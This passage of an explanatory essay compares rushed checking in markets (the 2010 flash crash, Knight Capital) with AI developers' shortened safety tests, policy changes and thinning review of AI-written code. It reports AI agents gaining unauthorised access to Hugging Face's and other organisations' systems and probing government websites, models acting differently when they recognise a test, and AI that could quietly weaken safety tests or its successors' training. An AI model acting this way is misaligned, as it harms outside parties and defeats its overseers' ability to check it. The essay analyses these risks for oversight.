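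Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that trading firms race for speed because exchanges are designed to accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time. Somebody then profits from being first even when everybody has the same information and equally good equipment. Firms therefore keep paying for faster links, and none can safely stop alone, as in the game between two companies that skip their checks. An exchange can change the rules for all of them at once.

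### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% from the previous day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash and, nearly five months later, published a joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Its summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), follows parts of the crash second by second.

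The trouble started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned.

| Time | What happened | What a person could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| By 2:30 pm | Standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion | A nervous market with far fewer buyers than that morning |
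| 2:32 | The fund's selling program started | Its settings, which ignored price and time |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini fell about 3% | A steep fall on any price screen |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to $58 million | The fall, but with no time to find its cause |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds | A halt, followed by rising prices |
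| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000 | Prices that were obviously wrong |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. But volume can rise without any new buyers. High-frequency traders are firms whose software makes very large numbers of trades and holds each position briefly. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing the same ones back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Trading like this raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

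Someone at the fund could have noticed the problem early by comparing the program's pace with that of an earlier sale. In that sale, the fund combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, or fewer than 250 a minute. On 6 May the program averaged about 2,700 a minute up to 2:45. Anyone watching could have calculated its pace within a few minutes of 2:32, without knowing what other traders were doing. The steep fall began at 2:41, which left about four minutes before the worst of it.

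One program doesn't fully explain the crash, though. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, but long-term sellers as a group, including the fund, had sold more than 80,000. Long-term buyers took only about 50,000. High-frequency traders couldn't absorb the remaining 30,000, because they rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined individual transactions from that day and the three days before it, and found that the most active of these traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. They apparently kept following their usual rules after those rules had stopped helping.

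The strangest prices came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so people could assess the situation. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might cancel their trades and how much risk they already carried. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

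The people who paused trading to check were doing what a careful reviewer should do, but for about 15 minutes their caution made the market worse. With so many firms absent, orders to sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as a cent that market makers post only because the rules require an offer. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. A pause for checking is much safer when it applies to the whole market, as the five-second halt in the E-mini did. In shares, each firm stopped on its own while other people's orders kept arriving.

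### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its failure is a clearer case of missed checks because the fault was its own and the warnings were on its own computers. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and hadn't retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Nobody at Knight checked the installation a second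 time, and no written rule required a second check.

At about 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system started sending staff e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff didn't generally read them. Anyone who opened the first one would have had 89 minutes to find out why a function unused for nine years was producing errors. Comparing the code on the eight servers would probably have taken a small part of that time.

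At 9:30 the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account meant for temporary holdings. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, gave no automatic alert and lagged when volume was high. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the servers sending new orders.

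Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. By the time Knight stopped the orders, after about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

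Knight's staff didn't have time to diagnose the fault, but they could have disconnected the system without a diagnosis. Stopping it after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million, assuming losses grew at a steady rate. The servers normally handled about 1% or more of US share trading, and losing a morning of that business would have cost far less. Knight had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, they tried to understand the problem before stopping the system.

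### Limits before an order leaves

The SEC had already adopted a rule in November 2010 that should have limited the damage from an error like Knight's. It requires brokers to set limits in advance on the total money at risk, for each customer and for the firm, and to block orders that would exceed them. Brokers must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they appear to duplicate earlier ones. Software can check every order before it is sent, so no person has to keep up with the trading.

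Such a limit could have saved Knight much of its loss. The firm built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, long and short, in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in the first second. That limit might have been too tight for an automatic block, but a firm-wide limit of $100 million on unexplained positions would still have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $7 million.

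Knight did have some controls. One capped order prices at 9.5% beyond the best current quote, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 that caused the losses. Knight also had position limits for some trading groups, but these didn't count unfilled orders. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after one desk traded on leftover test data. It fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. A limit on total exposure is useful because nobody has to predict which fault will cause the firm to exceed it.

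A bad trade can still fall within a firm's limits. If an analyst puts $5 million into the wrong company, the order passes as long as the firm allows trades of that size. The fund's sale in 2010 was deliberate, and a limit on total exposure probably wouldn't have stopped it, although a limit on how fast it sold might have. People also have to set the limits, and a trading desk will usually want them higher.

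There is little direct evidence of how often these limits prevent disasters, because blocked orders rarely become public. The best evidence is the case of Knight, a large firm that didn't connect its limits to its orders. In a yearly certificate under the rule, its chief executive had also certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this didn't mean its controls did comply. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the error had cost, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

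### Halts that apply to everyone

An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading for everyone when a price moves too far too fast, based on a threshold that officials chose in advance. The rule is the same whether the cause is a mistake or real news, because the halt is meant to give people time to find out which it is.

In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts for any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. It extended them to about a thousand companies in September. The United States already had market-wide halts, but the flash crash that May hadn't triggered them. Regulators later lowered the threshold, and a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

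The five-second halt in the E-mini is the most striking evidence for halts. Prices had been falling for minutes, and they steadied as soon as trading resumed. The regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers returned. No trader could have analysed the market in five seconds, so the halt seems to have worked by breaking the chain of programs reacting to one another. This one case can't prove that halts work, because prices may have been close to turning anyway.

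Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, used detailed Nasdaq order data to examine the trading halts introduced after the crash. They found that the mere existence of the rule changed how people traded. The halts interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but afterward prices became more volatile and trading became more expensive.

A badly set halt can also speed up a fall. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the system, blaming a "magnet effect" in which investors sell early because they fear a halt will trap them. The first halt gave investors 15 minutes to check the news, but it also gave them good reason to fear being trapped, because a further fall of two percentage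 points would close the market.

### Auctions at fixed intervals

Budish and colleagues propose instead that exchanges collect orders for a short interval and then hold an auction in which every trade takes place at the same price, rather than handle orders one at a time. They first suggested an interval of one second, and the later journal version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* suggests a tenth of a second. Exchanges already use auctions to open and close the trading day, and Taiwan's stock exchange held them every few seconds throughout the day until 2020.

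In the example of the £10.00 share, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its offer before the next auction. If it didn't, the other firms would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.02, and they would gain little by arriving first. With auctions every tenth of a second, a firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only when news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which is 0.01% of the time.

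The auction doesn't check orders, so a mistaken one enters with the rest, and a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to read it. But the auction does remove one reason to hurry. Firms could spend some of the interval on more careful automatic checks without losing a race, though nothing would require them to.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by about 17%. They measured the races and calculated what would happen without them, which assumes that traders wouldn't find a new way to profit at other investors' expense. In a letter to the futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued that auctions would attract more standing offers and so make small flash crashes less likely. This prediction is plausible, but the fund in 2010 could have sold just as many contracts through a series of auctions, and the price would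 still have fallen if few people wanted to buy.

### Slow judgements and fast execution

Finance has mostly used advice from language models in slower work. An analyst at a pension fund might ask a model to summarise a company's accounts and recommend whether to hold its shares for five years. Suppose the advice has a 5% chance of being wrong and a wrong choice would lose the fund £2 million. A check that caught every error would be worth £100,000 on average. If the analyst spends two days reading the accounts while the price moves against the fund by £10,000 a day, the delay loses £20,000, far less than the check is worth.

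If a trade on breaking news is worth £10,000 and the opportunity will be gone in a minute, before anyone can check the AI's advice, stopping to check means missing the trade. If the advice is wrong one time in 20 and a mistake loses £50,000, the check prevents an average loss of only £2,500. The firm does better to skip the check and limit the size of the trade. An automatic cap protects the firm whether the advice is bad by accident or because the AI has aims of its own, as long as the AI can't change the cap and the firm can bear each loss.

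A survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found in late 2024 that 75% of responding financial firms used AI. Firms said that 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The autonomous share may well have grown since then, and having a person in the process doesn't necessarily mean that the AI's output is adequately checked.

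A single transaction can also involve both slow and fast decisions. In 2010 the fund's decision to protect its shares was a slow one, and there is no sign that it was foolish. The damage came from the way a program carried it out, which a manager who checked only the reasons for selling would have missed. An AI agent that researches an investment, chooses it and sends the orders would combine the decision with the trading, so a person who approves its recommendation would also need to approve how quickly it may trade and at what price it must stop.

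Fast automation helps investors most of the time. In a report on algorithmic trading, SEC staff (2020) concluded that it had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types could make matters worse when markets were under stress. A firm that judges its software on ordinary days will therefore rarely see the risk.

### When many firms get the same advice

Several financial authorities worry that firms will rely on the same few models. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned that firms might take similar positions and act alike in a crisis. It raised the hypothetical risk that an autonomous trading model might learn that crises are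 profitable and act to make them more likely.

When many funds get similar AI advice, they can all trade at once and leave the market little time to absorb their orders. Suppose 50 funds each want to sell $100 million of the same shares after a disappointing report. If they spread the $5 billion over a 390-minute trading day, the market has to absorb about $13 million a minute. If they all use the same model to read the report and act at once, the market has to absorb $5 billion in the first minute. Each fund's order could still be within its limits, because those limits cover only its own trades.

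When 50 managers know they have all received the same AI recommendation to sell, the effect on checking may be worse than the effect on prices. Each manager knows the others may sell first. She could once have taken an hour to read the report, but now the price may move before she finishes the first page. If all the managers expected each other to check, they would each have the hour. Because they don't, they have less time to check, even if the company's prospects haven't changed and the advice is wrong.

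Financial trouble can spread within days without modern AI. In August 2007, a group of hedge funds that used similar statistical strategies lost heavily over a few days, apparently because some sold shares that the others also held, driving down prices. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Many of those customers knew each other and were exchanging warnings. If millions of savers asked the same few AI systems whether their bank was safe, a similar rush could happen among strangers.

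How likely this is depends on how similar the advice is. Funds have different goals and private data, and the same model can give different answers to differently worded questions. When one fund is forced to sell, another can also buy at a low price, if its adviser recommends it. But models often make the same mistakes, as the leaderboard comparison cited by Kuhle found. Regulators can't yet measure the overlap well. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that authorities still had gaps in their data on how financial firms use AI.

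Of the three checks, only a market-wide halt could interrupt a rush of this kind, since it responds to the combined effect on prices. But if everyone spends a 15-minute halt asking the same model what to do, they will probably return with the same orders. In 2010, traders could see that one cent was the wrong price for a well-known company's shares. A shared mistake about a company's debts would be much harder to spot. To counter it, somebody would have to know where else to look, find the mistake within 15 minutes, and have enough money and authority to buy while the others sell.

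## AI companies checking their own systems and code

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves how long to check their work. No authority can halt the whole industry for 15 minutes the way an exchange halts trading. Before releasing a new model, the companies test it for the harm it could do. They also review the code and research that go into the next model, much of which AI now produces. The time for each check depends on a timetable that the company sets while watching its rivals.

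People who take a model's advice without time to check it depend on what the developer's tests found before release. Reviewing AI-written code is one way of checking AI advice.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, evaluators sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" came from a current tester. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentions campaigners' fear that AI could make bioweapons easier to develop.

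OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation can shorten some tests with little loss. If a test has 1,000 fixed questions, and a person needs ten minutes to put each one to the model and grade the reply, the test takes about 167 hours by hand, but software could finish it in an afternoon. Software saves much less time when testers are looking for dangers that nobody has written questions about, because they have to try things and follow up surprises. It isn't clear how much of each kind of testing OpenAI cut.

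There is little later evidence on testing times, because companies rarely publish them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said later that month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. Anthropic has written more about its own difficulties. In 2024 its own rules required a round of tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their methods, and that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work. However, the longer interval also gives a model more time to improve between tests.

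A few extra days don't help with the slowest checks. In a post explaining its latest policy, Anthropic (2026) says its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so those tests no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. Trials in which people do real laboratory work give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive.

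A company in that position can hold the model back until the trial ends, or it can add safeguards without knowing whether they are needed. Anthropic chose safeguards, including filters that block content useful for making biological weapons, and put them into service in May 2025. Like giving a patient antibiotics before the laboratory results come back, this makes sense because a needless filter does much less harm than a missed danger. The approach works less well when the worry is the model's own aims, since nobody knows in advance what to filter.

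More testing time also helps little if a model behaves well because it recognises the test, as in the example from Kovařík and colleagues. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In February, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was getting harder to be sure its models had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

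Automation has sped up at least one check. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around its filters. In February it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that finds as many weaknesses as all of those outsiders combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it had compared with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but the result supports OpenAI's claim that automation can shorten tests. However, this kind of test suits automation unusually well, because a trick for getting past a filter is hard to find but easy to verify.

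### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, dates from September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up. This requirement applied regardless of what others did.

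Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the measures for the whole industry on its own. An appendix sets out when the company will delay. The main promises concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

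| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
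| Rivals are close and some have weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix but follows from what the appendix leaves out. It describes the situation that most resembles a race. In April, version 3.1 made it explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The formal model of a race with one prize supports the claim about pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, identifies this collective-action problem as the main justification.

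Every company can use the same argument. If each one loosens its rules because another might be careless, all of them end up with looser rules, even if none was careless to begin with. OpenAI had added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

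Still, the new policy has some merit. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives outsiders false comfort, and a promise to be careful if others are careful keeps rivals checking in a repeated contest. But this works only if each company can see how careful the others are. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about all its relevant competitors before it will match their precautions, and admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. The policy therefore tends to release Anthropic from its promise when the evidence is unclear, though it could have been written to hold Anthropic to the promise in those cases.

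The policy also affects when outsiders can check Anthropic's work. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of with each release. When outside review is required, the reviewers get the report within a week of the company's board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By the time they comment, Anthropic may already have acted on the report. It says it will try to have outside reviews finish before the board's own, but it does not require this.

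### Code that AI writes and people approve

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can read and comment on before somebody merges it into the shared code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and nobody outside has verified it. If its engineers still write as much code as they used to, there is now about five times as much code to review. If they write half as much, there is still about two and a half times as much.

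The figure doesn't show how carefully Anthropic's staff read that code. Careful reading matters more there than at most software companies because the code includes the programs that train and test the next model. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems widely used inside a developer could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about whether they are safe. It recommends code review as one of the defences. The August risk report lists reviews of pull requests among its "blocking interventions", which can stop a change before it takes effect. If reviewers approve such changes without reading them, the company loses a safeguard and may also weaken its release tests, because AI may have written the software that runs those tests.

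The best measurements of how review changes when AI writes most of the code come from a different company, a mid-sized business software firm studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The target counted merged pull requests per engineer, so it rewarded speed and gave no credit for reviewing. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

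| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Some of that would have happened without AI, and the researchers cautiously estimate AI's own effect at 1.46 times. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

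The company also had more developers, so it handled 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. For every 100 requests it had handled before, it now handled about 310. People reviewed roughly 211 of these, up from 89, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month before and after, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Review capacity seems to have a fixed limit, although approving without comment isn't always rubber-stamping, since a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say. Reviewers had less time for all code, and they didn't single out AI-written code for easier approval. Comparing requests by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review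 and took about 20% longer to get from that review to a merge.

### What flat quality figures can show

Despite all this, the measured quality of the code hardly changed. The merge rate fell by six points, which the researchers treat as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change because something went wrong, declined slightly as a share of all requests.

The merge rate is weak evidence about review, because it could be high and steady whether reviewers read the changes carefully or approved them unread. Reverts are more informative because they happen after review. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, reviewers catch half of these, and developers later notice and revert a quarter of the rest. Then 20 faults get through and developers revert five. If reviewers were so hurried that they caught only a tenth of the faults, 36 would get through and developers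 would revert nine. With so many pull requests, a rise from five to nine should be visible. The flat revert rate is therefore decent evidence that review didn't collapse and let through many more obvious faults.

It is much weaker evidence that people are still checking well. Automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the AI may have made fewer obvious mistakes than the programmers did. The old reviews may never have caught many faults, so losing some of those reviews would make little difference. And if faults take a year to cause trouble, nobody will revert them in the first months, however many get through. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

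The number of bug fixes per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all requests. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, although developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

A flat revert rate would not be reassuring if an AI had aims of its own. Developers revert changes that break something they can see and care about. A change that made a safety test slightly too easy to pass would break nothing, so nobody would revert it. It could probably be caught only if a person or an independent program reviewed it, and people now review a smaller share of changes.

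Public software projects have a similar problem. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of nearly 33,600 pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular projects, though the paper points out that a maintainer may read a change without leaving a trace. AI agents also wrote about 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests from people working with AI were closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members.

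Two findings suggest that AI isn't always the reason code gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it. "Fleet operators", who run many AI agents, were evidently getting less review even before the agents arrived, with a rate of about 50% at the start of 2024 that later fell below 30%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. When people do review AI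 code, they may be at least as thorough as before.

All of this evidence comes from public code or from a company that doesn't build frontier models. Staff at Anthropic or OpenAI may review the code that trains a model far more strictly than an internal web page, and they would be right to. Outsiders would need figures for each kind of code to know whether they do.

### Two months to recognise a warning

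Companies can also be slow to understand warning signs they have already seen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing internal tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws on a UN scientific panel's account of the incident. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The delay lasted about two months, even though the staff had full access and no enemy was rushing them.

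After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, as the 97 e-mails were already in inboxes at Knight Capital, but Anthropic searched for it only after a rival's disclosure. A search like this can take far less time than the evidence has gone unnoticed.

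Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two figures for each new generation of model. The first, time to build, is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to finish a review of predetermined scope. Each developer would also publish in advance a rule for what must be complete before the next major step. A company that starts the next generation while serious questions about the last one are still open builds up what the paper calls "review debt".

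Suppose a company builds a model in four months and one team checks it in two, so the team keeps up easily. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the company produces 12 models a year and the team can check only six. A second team would fix the backlog but wouldn't make any single review faster. By the time the review of one model is finished, the company has built two more, perhaps with help from the unchecked model. Only a faster check or a pause solves that, and tracking how long building and checking take would show when the problem began.

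The paper doesn't treat equal times for training and review as a danger line, and its authors see no reason in principle why a review must take less time than training. The length of a review doesn't show how good it is. They expect companies to game both clocks, for instance by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hard questions. They want an outside supervisor to keep the clocks eventually, but the first companies to publish would have to keep their own. They caution that the two-month delay at OpenAI is one case and doesn't establish a general ratio of building to checking. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if companies take up ideas like this.

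The paper's claim that publishing the clocks would do little harm to a company's competitive position, because they reveal how it is governed and not what its models can do, seems slightly optimistic. A rival that learns that building time has fallen from four months to one also learns how fast it must work to keep up, and in the race model, information about rivals' strength made matters worse. A company could reduce this problem by publishing the numbers some months late. The clocks would also have missed the OpenAI incident while it was happening, since it took place during internal testing, before any release. To catch such an incident, a company would have to record the time between a warning sign and an adequate assessment of it, which the paper also recommends measuring.

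### Slowing down before or after an incident

Companies did slow down in the second half of 2026, which is the best evidence that competition doesn't always win. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's steps in September. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* covers Anthropic's announcement of 30 November.

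| Company and month | What it slowed | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its discovery that its models had entered outside systems |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A further incident in a training run on 20 September |
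| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November | The start of its next model's training, moved to January | No incident, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei |

The first three pauses followed incidents. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, which would also put the incidents before the pause. The companies could evidently have stopped for a few weeks at any time, and they did so when a problem had become public or was about to.

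The shelved release is a better sign, because it shows that a check could stop a launch. Testers found a fault, and OpenAI gave up the launch because of it, before any customer had used the model. But this happened about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when regulators and reporters were watching closely, so it is hard to say whether the same test result would have stopped a launch in the spring.

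There is some evidence that companies delay models even when no incident has prompted them to. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an October exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed reasons to distrust Anthropic. Amodei replied by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model, apparently before the summer's incidents came to light. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Companies may have delayed other models without telling anyone, in which case they are less reactive than they appear.

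Company leaders have also said they want to slow down together. In September, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders' position is that none of them can slow down alone.

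This is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone and neither dropped out of the race. A company can slow down alone for weeks and stay in the race, but probably not for a year. Amodei calls the November delay of at least six weeks substantial, because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. He puts the lead of US over Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. Companies also have a financial reason not to delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. Spread over ten years, that would be about $1 billion a week, though the company can use the computers for other work during a delay.

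Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company slowing down before harm occurs. Mathur reports that Amodei wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft before training began. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and it had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Accounts differ on what it has paused. Mathur describes a later start to pre-training, the first stage of building a model, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases. These are separate steps, and Anthropic may have taken both.

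Pressure may have played a part. Eleven days earlier, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. The article also said that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic could also learn from the summer's incidents, including its own.

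The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's newly listed shares rose 8%. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a six-month delay or to a rival's release in the meantime. Amodei says that Anthropic may extend the delay if its progress on safety falls short by January. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then, the extension will hurt Anthropic much more than the first six weeks did.

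## Rules and designs that keep a check in place

A delay like Anthropic's gives people more time for all their checks. A hospital ward or an air-defence crew can't stop for six weeks, so staff must fit each check around decisions that keep arriving. They can check earlier, check afterwards, or save their time for the cases that matter most. Managers can also make a check harder to skip, and governments can require it of every competitor. Each of these measures takes time somewhere. Most of them also leave the same record as rubber-stamping, a signature, so it matters whether an inspector could tell a month later that somebody had really checked.

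### Checking a plan before anyone needs it

People can check a rule once, without hurry, and then let others act on it quickly. The sepsis guideline and a broker's limits on its own trading both work this way. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar with AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan for how it will update its software and test each update. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

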